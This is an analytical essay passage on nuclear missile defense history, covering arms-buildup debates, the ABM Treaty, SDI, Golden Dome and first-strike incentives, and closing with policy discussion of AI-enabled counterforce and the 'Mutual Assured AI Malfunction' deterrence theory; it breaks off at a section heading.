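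Independent reviewers caught many of the problems, often years in advance. In 1998, four years before Bush ordered the system deployed, a panel under the retired general Larry Welch warned that the national missile defense program was in a "rush to failure". In 2012, the National Academies recommended a complete overhaul of GMD, with new interceptors and more radars, but the Pentagon decided to improve the existing system step by step. The American Physical Society's *Missile Defense Systems* (2022), a statement by its board, calls for rigorous tests under realistic conditions and regular independent reviews.

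## Did missile defense cause offensive buildups?

A defense can perform badly and still do harm if it leads a rival to build more weapons. Critics have said this about missile defense since the early 1960s. But both superpowers kept adding to their forces for most of the Cold War, so some buildup followed almost any defense, and that timing alone is weak evidence that the defense caused it.

Better evidence comes from timing, motives, and what the rival would have built anyway. A buildup that reacts to a defense should begin after the defense does, or at least after the first serious news of it. Officials' private papers should show them worrying about the defense, since in public they may name whatever threat helps their budget. It is hardest to know what the rival would have built with no defense to overcome, but periods when governments limited or abandoned their defenses offer a rough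 comparison.

It also matters whether the rival built more weapons or different ones. A country can shrink its arsenal while making each remaining missile better at getting past interceptors.

### The action-reaction thesis

McNamara made the best-known version of the argument that missile defense causes offensive buildups in a speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco on September 18, 1967. He said that the United States and the Soviet Union influenced each other's plans whatever their intentions, and that even "realistically potential actions" by one side would trigger reactions by the other. "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race," he said, in a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). He repeated his earlier warning that the Soviets would expand their offensive forces enough to cancel out a heavy American defense, but in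 the same speech he announced Sentinel, the light defense against China, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967).

McNamara had not always worried about overbuilding. In December 1962, he privately advised President Kennedy to take the estimate of the nuclear forces the country needed, then "double it and buy it". General caution was enough to produce a large arsenal even though the Soviets had no working missile defense at the time.

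Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) make the fullest attack on the thesis in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*. They accept that the two countries responded to each other, but reject the idea that American programs drove the competition and the related hope that American restraint would have led to Soviet restraint. They quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, who said of the Soviets in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

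Their most useful evidence is a 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. It concluded that the Soviets did respond to American technological advances, but that the size of their buildup depended mainly on their own defense industry's desire for steady production. If so, a new American weapon might change the design of Soviet missiles without much changing how many the factories built.

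The interviews in the study are weaker evidence, because many of the former officials who called the thesis "foolish" or "deeply flawed" had helped run the American programs in question. The study also quotes the Pentagon's history of the arms competition, which rejects sweeping claims about action and reaction. But the same passage also rejects sweeping claims about "inexorable Soviet designs" and describes "complex patterns of mutual influence".

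The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that the United States was never the lead cause of an action-reaction arms race. Even if that is true, McNamara could still be right, because his thesis applied to both countries. The Soviets deployed a defense first in the 1960s, so the question is whether the Americans reacted to it.

### Moscow's interceptors and the American MIRV

The main suspect is the MIRV, which let one missile attack several targets. Its development overlapped with the Soviet work on defense.

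| Year | Soviet defenses | American missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | A test interceptor destroys a medium-range missile | Work on decoys and similar aids speeds up |
| 1962 | | Engineers conceive of separately aimed warheads |
| 1964 | The Galosh interceptor appears in a Moscow parade | |
| 1966 | Construction is under way around Moscow | The government decides to enlarge the Minuteman's third stage so that it can carry MIRVs |
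| 1967 | The Soviets cancel Aurora, a planned defense of wider territory | McNamara makes MIRVs public |
| 1970–71 | The Moscow system begins operating | The first MIRVs enter service on land and at sea |

Decoys fit the action-reaction pattern well. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* reports that the Air Force's work on them accelerated in 1961 alongside new intelligence estimates of Soviet defenses.

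The MIRV has a more mixed origin. According to the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, the key year was 1962, when several technologies came together. Weapons laboratories had designed small thermonuclear warheads, and engineers had built space vehicles that could put several satellites into different orbits. The same principle allowed a "bus" on top of a missile to release each warhead toward a different target. The designers had a growing list of Soviet targets to cover.

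McNamara also capped the number of missiles to limit cost, and most of the pressure to improve the land-based missiles then went into what each one carried, according to Buchonnet's *MIRV* (1976), a formerly secret history written at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Extra warheads would have been attractive under that cap even if the Soviets had never built an interceptor.

The decision to deploy MIRVs owes more to Soviet defenses. In a late 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara reported that the Soviets were building six interceptor complexes around Moscow, with 96 launchers, and that intelligence analysts disagreed about whether a second system, called Tallinn, could stop missiles or only aircraft. He admitted that the United States could "only conjecture" about how far the Soviets would go, but wrote that planners had to assume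 they would have defenses around their major cities by the early 1970s. He listed a new Minuteman with three MIRVs and faster work on Poseidon, a submarine missile, as ways to offset "actual or potential changes" in Soviet forces.

This is good evidence of motive, because McNamara was advising the president in private. But the first development he mentioned in the memo was the growth of the Soviet missile force. Analysts now expected the Soviets to have 450 to 540 of their two newest types of ICBM by mid-1968, up from the 300 to 360 they had expected a year earlier. The MIRV program was a response to those missiles as well as to the interceptors.

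The United States had no deployed missile defense, so the new Soviet missiles were not a response to one either. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) finds that missile defense was not a factor in the Soviet decision of about 1969 on future ICBMs, which suggests that Soviet planners were not acting in anticipation of an American system. By then, Soviet officials understood that fairly simple decoys could defeat missile defense.

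Krepon's *Why MIRV?* collects several explanations that American officials gave the public for the MIRV. McNamara told Life magazine in 1967 that MIRVs would exhaust Soviet defenses and match the size of weapons more closely to their targets. He called it "more important" that the United States was exploiting a major technological advance. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told Congress in 1969 that the country had to hedge against interceptors around a number of Soviet cities.

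The strategist Albert Wohlstetter disagreed. He told senators that year that several warheads falling on the same target would be enough to counter a defense, so the point of aiming them separately was to hit separate targets. He was right that simpler multiple warheads already existed, but his argument does not exclude defense as a motive, because a nuclear interceptor can destroy several warheads flying close together and a MIRV bus can space them out.

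Technological momentum probably mattered too. *The Origins of MIRV* (1973), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the MIRV as so closely tied to the arms race that it would be very hard to control separately. Krepon, an arms control analyst who often criticized missile defense, thinks technology explains when MIRVs arrived better than why there were so many. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), he says the two main causes were the growing Soviet missile force and the American wish to be able to destroy missiles and bases as well as cities. He treats Soviet defenses as a real but secondary reason.

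The Soviets never built the nationwide missile defense that American planners feared. Baklitskiy and colleagues recount that after Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, Moscow suspended a plan to protect all Soviet territory. It canceled the less ambitious Aurora system in 1967 because Soviet radars and computers were not good enough. The United States was therefore preparing to overcome a defense that the Soviets had already found too difficult to build.

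### Was there a race at all?

In 1974, Wohlstetter published two articles in Foreign Policy that attacked the idea of a strategic arms race. He called the action-reaction idea a "portentous tautology". He compared American forecasts of Soviet forces with what the Soviets built, and traced American nuclear forces and spending over time. He did not think the United States was racing, because its total number of strategic nuclear weapons had fallen.

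A 2019 exchange of letters, Arms Control Today's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate*, shows that the dispute continues. Gregory Jones, who prepared many of Wohlstetter's figures, defends them as facts that his opponents ignored. Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather wrote a famous reply to Wohlstetter, objects that the articles left out the rapid growth in American missile warheads. He adds that American officials in those years regularly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the progress of Soviet multiple warheads.

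The answer depends partly on whether one counts warheads or explosive power. A Minuteman I carried one 1.2-megaton warhead, while a Minuteman III carried three of about 170 kilotons each, or roughly half a megaton in total. Replacing one with the other was therefore a buildup in warheads but a reduction in explosive power. The number of warheads matters more to a rival that has to protect its silos or intercept incoming warheads.

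Wohlstetter's complaint that the thesis is tautological is fair when applied to its loosest versions. If any new weapon counts as a reaction to something the other side did or might do, no evidence could prove the thesis wrong. It can be tested only when someone names a particular defense and a particular response.

### The ABM Treaty

The best evidence of what happened when governments limited missile defenses comes from the treaty that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972. Five years earlier, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had refused to accept that defensive weapons contributed to the arms race. The treaty prohibited nationwide defenses. Each country could keep two sites, one near its capital and one near an ICBM field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward so that they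 could not guide interceptors. In 1974, the two governments cut the limit to one site each.

Nixon and Brezhnev also signed an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for ICBMs and submarine missiles. That June, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress that limiting defenses "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*.

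Warhead numbers kept rising anyway. By the mid-1970s, American ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads. The Soviets put their first MIRVed missile into service in 1974 and were soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). In 1990, under the START arms reduction treaty's counting rules, the United States had 8,210 warheads on its land- and sea-based missiles and the Soviet Union had 9,416.

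A buildup on this scale could happen without a missile defense to drive it. In March 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told senators that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if the Soviets had no missile defense. By then the treaty had limited the Soviets to a token defense, but the American deployment went ahead.

Once both countries had MIRVs, they could react to each other's offensive weapons. Buchonnet's history concludes that American MIRVs probably escalated the arms race insofar as the Soviets thought these weapons improved America's ability to strike first. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center paper, argues that Nixon and Kissinger hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority but misjudged how quickly the Soviets would develop their own.

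However, the 1972 agreements limited launchers as well as defenses, so the warhead totals cannot isolate the effect of limiting defenses. The agreements did not limit warheads, which gave both countries a reason to fit more of them onto each missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* argues that arms control hastened the spread of MIRVs in this way. The limit on defenses may have reduced the pressure to build, while the limit on launchers may have redirected that pressure toward adding warheads.

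Both governments had a chance to ban MIRVs and avoided it. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the American proposal would have let the United States keep making and stockpiling MIRVs it had already tested, while the Soviet proposal would have let the Soviets keep testing. He thought a cynic might suspect the two sides of cooperating to keep MIRVs. In 1974, Kissinger said he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully, though Krepon believes Kissinger and the other main participants had understood the consequences perfectly well.

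The treaty may have prevented a larger buildup. If both countries had gone on to build national defenses, each would have had another reason to add warheads. We can't tell from the record after 1972 how many more they would have added.

### The Soviet response to SDI

For SDI, the evidence of motive is much better. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry, left an archive of official documents and notes. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the archive to reconstruct what the Soviets planned, built and shelved.

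The Soviets did very little at first. The commission that supervised their weapons programs planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, soon after Reagan's speech, and none dealt with his missile defense initiative. A group of experts under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototypes of lasers and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

Soviet weapons makers were more enthusiastic, since a big American program helped them argue for funding. In July 1985, the government approved two broad programs, one for ground-based missile defense and the other for weapons in space. Most of the projects in them already existed, though together they looked like a Soviet version of SDI. Managers even included the Mir space station, probably to secure its funding. Skif, a project to put a satellite-destroying laser into orbit, dated from 1976. Its first spacecraft had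 begun as a mock-up and carried no working weapon. It failed to reach orbit in May 1987 because of a software error, and work on Skif had stopped by September.

The Soviets soon preferred defeating an American missile defense to copying it. In October 1986, two days after Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev failed to agree on arms cuts at Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. Engineers studied missiles that would burn out sooner, heat-absorbing coatings, and missiles that would rotate so a laser could not heat one spot for long. One design gave a heavy ICBM eight separate second stages, so a defense would face eight targets instead of one while the engines were still burning.

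None of the measures to protect missiles entered service under this program. The Soviets intended to use them only if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. In that case, they would have built them into the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s. Podvig thinks these plans helped the Soviet leaders go ahead with arms reductions by making them confident that they could overcome a shield if one ever appeared. In 1987, they stopped insisting that the United States limit SDI first.

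Three projects had reached flight tests by 1990. Two were ground-based anti-satellite weapons, one of which was in service only from 1991 to 1993. The third was Albatros, a warhead that would glide through the atmosphere to avoid detection and interception. Engineers had proposed it in 1987 to get past American defenses, and they flew it twice in 1990. The collapse of the Soviet Union interrupted the tests, but Russia kept the project.

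These documents contradict the popular story that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union. Most of the planned Soviet response was never built, and the expensive parts had begun before SDI. The documents also undermine the American hope that SDI would persuade the Soviets to stop investing in missiles. Podvig (2013) writes that it had "exactly the opposite effect". That is true of research but less clearly true of the missiles the Soviets fielded, because they were already modernizing their force when SDI began and would have needed new missiles in the 1990s anyway.

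SDI did not enlarge the Soviet arsenal, though it probably delayed cuts. At Reykjavik, the Soviets offered deep reductions and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit missile defense. Five years later, START required each country to cut to 4,900 missile warheads.

Soviet leaders held back a set of countermeasures on conditions that included the United States remaining in the ABM Treaty. Their plans are at least partial evidence that American restraint led to restraint by others, although Trachtenberg and his coauthors say they found no evidence that it ever did.

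### Russia and China since 2002

The United States left the treaty in 2002. In 2018, President Vladimir Putin announced a group of new weapons that he described as a direct response (Lamb and Grego, 2026, *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*). They include Avangard, a maneuvering glider launched by an ICBM; Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. All three avoid the long arc through space that American homeland interceptors depend on.

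Putin had reasons to blame Washington whatever his real motives were, but the weapons' designs support his explanation. Ordinary ballistic missiles can already reach any American city, and much sooner than an underwater drone could. The unusual weapons are most valuable to a country that fears its ballistic missiles may one day be stopped.

The timing fits his account less well. Albatros, a glider like Avangard, was 15 years old when the United States left the treaty. Russia tested it again in February 2004 and presented it as an answer to the new American defense. American missile defense can explain why the Soviets began work on gliders and why Russia continued it, but the idea cannot have come from the withdrawal from the treaty.

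Meanwhile, Russia's arsenal kept shrinking. In 2010, when the United States already had interceptors in Alaska and California, the two countries signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The cuts might have gone further without the interceptors, since Baklitskiy and colleagues report that Russia had serious reservations about more reductions while missile defenses remained unlimited.

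China is the most important case of a growing arsenal, and the hardest to explain. It has been building 350 new missile launchers. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Fetter attributes this partly to American missile defense. The US Defense Department wrote in 2022 that Chinese leaders worry about an American breakthrough that would make their missiles ineffective. The department has no obvious reason to exaggerate that worry, because doing so would put blame on its own program.

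But 350 launchers are far more than China would need just to overwhelm today's defense, which can engage only 22 warheads if it fires two interceptors at each. The number makes more sense if Chinese planners expect to lose most of their missiles before launching them. Suppose each launcher holds a missile with one warhead, and an American attack destroys nine-tenths of the 350. The defense could engage 22 of the 35 that remain.

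Baklitskiy and colleagues believe that planners in Russia and China fear an attack of this kind, carried out largely with precise conventional weapons. Building more silos would be a reasonable response to the threat of one even without the interceptors. China may also want a larger arsenal for other reasons, such as its rivalry with the United States over Taiwan. In 2021, they wrote that China's motives for expanding were still unclear.

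Smaller nuclear powers have more reason to worry about even a modest defense. France and Britain have long planned their forces to get past the interceptors around Moscow. France introduced improved warheads. Britain announced a higher limit on its warhead stockpile, a rare case in which a defense contributed to such an increase.

It is too early to judge Golden Dome by its effects. Lamb and Grego predict that it will lead rivals to add warheads, gliders, weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit, and ways to attack satellites. But the New START limits lapsed in February 2026, so Russia can legally add warheads to its existing missiles, and Lamb and Grego warn that it could do so quickly. If Russia does so in the next few years, analysts will have trouble separating the effect of Golden Dome from the effect of losing the treaty.

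### Why rivals respond to defenses that do not work

Rivals have to choose their weapons years before they know how good a defense will be. Underestimating the defense is the worse mistake, because it may leave a country unable to retaliate, while overestimating it wastes money.

American planners thought the same way about Soviet defenses. In his 1967 speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case". A few months earlier, he had told reporters that the evidence about Soviet defenses made little difference, because planners had to assume that a limited system could grow into a capable one. *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (Sankaran, 2025) describes how the Pentagon formalized this attitude by planning against a "greater than expected" threat, meaning a Soviet defense better than the highest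 intelligence estimates.

This measure produced a much larger force than the Pentagon's own standard required. By the late 1960s, American forces could destroy 50 percent of the Soviet population and 80 percent of Soviet industry, although officials considered 20 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry enough for assured destruction. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, later defended the practice, saying, "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business."

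Sankaran thinks the United States now gives Russia and China similar grounds for worry through what he calls "technological creep", in which engineers and military agencies develop weapons with surprisingly powerful new abilities before policymakers have debated how those abilities might affect nuclear stability. Each improvement looks sensible to the people working on it, and the improvements accumulate without anyone having to intend a threat to Russia.

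Sankaran's clearest example is the Navy's SM-3 interceptor. In the 1990s, American and Russian negotiators tried to separate regional defenses from strategic ones, using an interceptor speed of 3 km per second as the dividing line. They also agreed not to test regional defenses against targets faster than 5 km per second or with ranges above 3,500 km. The SM-3s that the United States later placed in Europe were faster than 3 km per second. American officials ridiculed Russian officials who worried that such interceptors might stop ICBMs, according to Greg Thielmann, a former State Department official whom Sankaran quotes. Congress then ordered a test of the SM-3 against an ICBM-type target, which it intercepted in 2020.

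Another case is the effort to put several kill vehicles on one interceptor. Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled it in 2009, saying it was meant for a more complex threat from Russia or China. The Pentagon revived it in 2015 and now expects to use the technology in its next homeland interceptor. Throughout this period, the US government stated in official documents that its homeland defense was not aimed at either country. A Chinese planner who believed those statements would still have had to consider what a later administration might do with the equipment. In 2025, Trump ordered a defense against "peer" adversaries.

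Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, also quoted in the South China Morning Post, says the two sides tend to make opposite errors. A country facing a missile defense usually overestimates it, while the country building it usually concludes that it doesn't have enough. The builder knows about its failed tests and missing radars, but the rival pays more attention to the program's budget and stated goal.

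Worst-case planning explains why rivals respond, but not how strongly. Taken literally, it would justify unlimited arsenals. In 1987, Soviet officials carefully studied what SDI could do, found cheap ways to defeat it, and decided that most of them did not need to be built yet. After 2002, Russia had less money and a treaty that limited American warheads as well as its own. Rivals seem to build less when they are confident in their countermeasures and when an agreement limits how bad the worst case can become.

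### How strong the case is in each episode

| Episode | Did defenses lead to more warheads? | Did defenses lead to new kinds of weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow system, 1960s | Partly, through MIRVs; moderate confidence | Yes for decoys, partly for MIRVs; moderate to high confidence |
| ABM Treaty, after 1972 | Not the main cause, since warheads multiplied while defenses were small; high confidence | Mostly no, since MIRVs already existed; moderate confidence |
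| SDI, 1983 to 1991 | No, but it probably delayed cuts; moderate to high confidence | Yes in research, though few reached service; high confidence |
| Russia since 2002 | No while New START's limits lasted, though cuts may have been smaller; moderate confidence | Yes, as an important cause among several; moderate to high confidence |
| China since 2002 | Possibly, as one cause among several; low confidence | Probably, for weapons that avoid interceptors; moderate confidence |
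| Golden Dome | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

Critics have a stronger case that missile defense changed the kinds of weapons rivals built than that it increased the size of their arsenals. The largest increase in warheads came after the 1972 ABM Treaty, when neither superpower had a defense large enough to justify building more warheads to overwhelm it. But new kinds of weapons can also raise the numbers later. American officials adopted MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, partly to get past Soviet interceptors, and both countries kept adding them for years after the treaty had removed that reason.

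## Does strategic defense weaken deterrence, and could AI revive the problem?

A missile shield could make nuclear war more likely by tempting a government to strike first in a crisis, even if no rival added warheads in response.

### Why a shield favors the side that strikes first

Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would leave the other with 100. One of them builds a shield that can stop 80 warheads. If its rival launches all 1,000 warheads, the shield blocks 8 percent of them. If the shield's owner strikes first, the rival can retaliate with only 100 warheads, and the shield blocks 80 percent of them.

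| | Warheads that hit the owner if the rival strikes first | Warheads that hit the owner if the owner strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1,000 | 100 |
| Shield that stops 80 | 920 | 20 |
| Same shield, but 500 of the rival's warheads survive | 920 | 420 |

In the first two rows, striking first reduces the number of warheads that hit the shield's owner by 900, with or without the shield. The shield still adds to the temptation to strike first, because damage does not rise in proportion to the number of warheads. A few hundred could destroy every large city, so reducing the number that land from 1,000 to 920 hardly helps. Reducing it from 100 to 20 helps much more, and a desperate leader might think the country could survive that.

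The rival can do the same arithmetic, so if it expects an attack, it would rather fire its 1,000 warheads than wait and have 100 left. The shield's owner knows this, which gives it another reason to strike first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper about races to build AI, includes a simple formula for this temptation. A first strike has a chance π of disarming the rival, which brings the attacker a gain V. If the strike fails, retaliation does damage D. The attacker pays a cost I in either case. Attacking is worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is more than zero, so the gain has to exceed

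V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

A shield raises π because it can intercept some of the missiles that the attack misses. With invented values of 1,000 for D and 10 for I, raising π from 50 to 90 percent lowers the necessary gain from 1,020 to about 122, and raising it to 99 percent lowers the gain to about 20. The formula assumes that waiting is safe. Leaders who expect an attack at any moment would accept a smaller gain.

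The last row of the table suggests a remedy. If the rival keeps enough warheads on submarines at sea for 500 to survive a first strike, the same shield stops only 16 percent of the retaliation. The danger depends on how many warheads would survive compared with how many the shield could stop, more than on the size of the whole arsenal.

### Why even good defenses may be bad

The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued since the 1980s that even effective defenses may be undesirable. In *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Glaser and Fetter (2001) review the Cold War reasons for this view. Besides the cost-exchange ratio and the temptation to strike first, they describe a spiral of suspicion. Each superpower would have seen its own defenses as a way to reduce the harm from a war, but could reasonably have seen the other's as an attempt to gain a nuclear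 advantage.

They thought a determined American effort to block Russian or Chinese retaliation would cause alarm whether or not it succeeded. A working shield would leave both countries open to American threats, and even a failed one would make them wonder why the United States had tried so hard. Both countries believed that the threat of American retaliation already kept the United States safe, so they would conclude that it wanted more than safety. This helps explain why a defense with a poor test record can still worry a rival.

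Glaser and Fetter thought only some defenses had these effects. The mutual fear of a first strike arises only when each country could destroy much of the other's arsenal. North Korea can't destroy American nuclear forces, so a defense that worked only against North Korea would not create that fear. They also pointed out that the main Cold War objection to missile defense was that it would not work, and that some of its firmest opponents said they would support a system that worked.

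### Limited defenses and accidental launches

Supporters reply that a limited defense doesn't weaken the deterrent effect of a large arsenal. Glaser and Fetter largely accept this. The Clinton administration was considering 100 to 250 interceptors, while Russia wanted to keep 1,500 warheads. Deaile's *Missile Defense Reimagined*, an article in an Air Force journal, similarly argues that the United States has preserved stability by keeping few interceptors and making the number public.

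But Glaser and Fetter considered Russia's forces at the time highly vulnerable to an American attack. If such an attack had destroyed nine-tenths of 1,500 warheads, Russia would have had 150 left to face as many as 250 interceptors. China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, each with one warhead.

A limited defense can also grow. Large radars and satellites take much longer to build than interceptors, so a country that already has them can expand its defense quickly. Glaser and Fetter thought other countries could compensate by keeping more warheads or the means to add them. Russia would then cut its arsenal less, and China would expand its arsenal more.

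Supporters also argue that deterrence can fail. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) objects that the case for leaving people exposed assumes every rational leader will be very cautious. The Lexington Institute's *Missile Defense Neglected Fundamentals* adds that the lack of nuclear attacks so far does not prove deterrence works.

Retaliation also cannot deter an accidental launch. A shield might stop one, but it may make accidents more likely. Glaser and Fetter warned that Russia might respond to American defenses by keeping more of its missiles ready to fire at short notice, and they doubted that the defenses could stop a missile launched by mistake. If a shield stopped half of all accidental launches but the rival's response doubled their number, people would be no safer than before. Nobody knows either number, so the risk of accidents is not a clear argument for or against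 a shield.

Glaser and Fetter's remedies would change US capabilities. The United States could build interceptors near North Korea that could not reach missiles launched from inside Russia, reduce the weapons that threaten Russian forces, or sign agreements that limit missiles and defenses together. It would also have to accept that China would build more missiles. They expected all this to be politically difficult. Promising not to misuse a shield, as Reagan had already tried, would have been much easier.

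### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik on October 11 and 12, 1986. According to the Nuclear Museum, Reagan had already offered to share SDI with the Soviet Union around the time of their first summit, in 1985, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible.

This time, Reagan raised the fear of a first strike himself. According to the American record of the first afternoon, a *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he acknowledged Gorbachev's concern that the United States might attack and then use its defenses to block retaliation. Reagan said the country had no such capability, "and that is not our objective". He proposed a treaty under which both countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles and the United States would share the benefits of its defenses. Neither country would then have ballistic missiles to launch in a first strike from behind a shield. Reagan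 also recalled that the United States had not used its nuclear monopoly after the Second World War to dictate to the world.

Gorbachev said he could not take the offer to share seriously. He pointed out that the Americans would not let the Soviets have oil drilling equipment or even milk factories, and said that giving away their most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought the benefits would not be shared. The next morning, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he added that sharing was in America's interest because a technology available to everyone would not be a threat.

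In the last session at Reykjavik, Reagan suggested eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years, and Gorbachev was willing. Both countries would stay in the ABM Treaty during that time. But Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI testing to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. According to a Soviet record, the *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan compared the shield to a gas mask, to be kept in case a "nuclear maniac" rebuilt the missiles. Gorbachev said he had heard about gas masks and maniacs "probably ten times already" and was still not convinced. He said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test defenses in space while he was giving up his missiles.

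Reagan may well have meant what he said, but he would leave office in January 1989, long before there was a shield to share. He even remarked that future leaders might decide the system cost too much to deploy. His promise depended on intentions that a successor could change. Gorbachev wanted instead a limit on tests in the atmosphere and in space, where Soviet intelligence had some chance of seeing them. Sharing would have been awkward even for a willing president, since a country that knows exactly how a shield works can design missiles to get past it.

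Fear of a first strike may not have been Gorbachev's main reason for refusing. He told Reagan that SDI did not worry him militarily, because the Soviet Union would respond differently. He said his difficulty was persuading his people and allies to accept cuts while the ABM Treaty was being destroyed. The National Security Archive, which published many of the summit documents, reports that by October 30 he had largely accepted Reagan's wording on SDI research, too late for a deal. Its researchers concluded that an agreement would have required "an exceptional level of trust", according to History News Network's *Previously Secret U.S. and Soviet Documents on the 1986 Reagan-Gorbachev Summit*.

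### Golden Dome's revised aims

Golden Dome's first stage, due in 2028, has a narrower goal than the full shield Trump ordered. In September 2026, General Guetlein said the program would prioritize stopping "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", the Arms Control Association reported. A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on the leaders who would order retaliation.

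Officials say that Golden Dome supports deterrence. In April, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard testimony that it "will complement our nuclear deterrent" by defending against accidental, unauthorized, rogue, decapitation and coercive attacks. In an opening statement to the committee, Guetlein presented the program as a response to growing Chinese and Russian arsenals. A speaker in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* imagined China firing a single missile at the United States to test American resolve during an invasion of Taiwan. The speaker argued that being able to stop that missile would give American leaders time to decide what to do.

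Protecting leaders can improve stability. If an enemy could kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation, the United States would be under pressure to launch its missiles at the first sign of attack, before it could rule out a false alarm. A small defense around Washington, like Russia's around Moscow, would reduce that pressure and still leave other American cities open to retaliation. However, the same defense would also make American leaders safer if they started the war themselves.

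Critics of Golden Dome are judging more than its first stage. Lamb and Grego call the proposal "destabilizing and dangerous", and Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that it could cause an arms race without providing the protection it promises. Deaile thinks Golden Dome could offer some protection against rogue states and reassure allies, but could undermine deterrence with Russia and China unless the United States limits it.

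Space-based interceptors closely fit the first-strike example. The 7,800 satellites in CBO's estimate could engage only ten missiles launched together, which would hardly matter in a full Russian attack. But after an American first strike, Russia might have a few dozen missiles left, and crews might launch them at different times from different places. Different satellites would be in range of each launch, so the same constellation could stop more than ten missiles in total.

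Russian and Chinese planners therefore have little reason to be reassured by the revised aims. The first stage will link sensors and weapons, which is part of the groundwork for a larger shield, and a second stage is due by 2035.

### How AI might threaten retaliation

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could one day help a country escape retaliation altogether. Their possible "superweapons" include the anti-missile system already mentioned, a "transparent ocean" in which new detection methods would reveal hidden submarines, and AI that could find every mobile missile launcher. They distinguish these from weapons that would bring "subnuclear dominance", such as a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear arsenal usable.

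Detection and missile defense would make each other more effective. In the first-strike example, better detection would let fewer warheads survive. If it cut the number from 100 to 50, a shield that could stop 80 might stop all of them.

The blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by pimpale, describes how such an attack might unfold in the 2030s, with either the United States or China well ahead in AI. In peacetime, most of a country's nuclear weapons sit in known places: silos, submarine ports, airfields and the garrisons of mobile launchers. Missiles fired from submarines near the country's coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while its leaders would need more than fifteen to assess the attack and order a response. The attacker would still have to find the few submarines at sea and shoot down whatever else survived. According to the post, this last step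 "makes the whole scheme viable" and might take about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and his coauthors expect rivals to act before such weapons appear. A country that built superintelligence might gain sole control of it and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger them all, so other governments would have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and his coauthors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

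*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that governments would escalate in steps against a rival's AI project. They would first spy on it. Agents or hackers could then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear program. If that failed, a government could openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and build increasingly capable successors.

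There is some precedent for considering an attack of this kind. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program before China produced a bomb.

In this theory, a fortified data center corresponds to a missile shield. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long, and even rumors of the work could convince a rival that someone was trying to win. Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to agree not to fortify data centers, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 not to build nationwide missile defenses. They also propose placing large data centers far from cities, agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation, and using AI inspectors that could check a project without revealing its secrets.

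This creates a problem for people who want to defend AI laboratories. The paper urges companies to protect their models from theft by terrorists, but its theory works only if foreign governments can spy on those companies and damage their work. Because governments have far more resources than terrorist groups, there may be a level of security that would stop terrorists but not governments. A company would have trouble knowing when it had reached that level, and a rival might see every improvement as the start of a dash for superintelligence.

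### Would threats of sabotage work?

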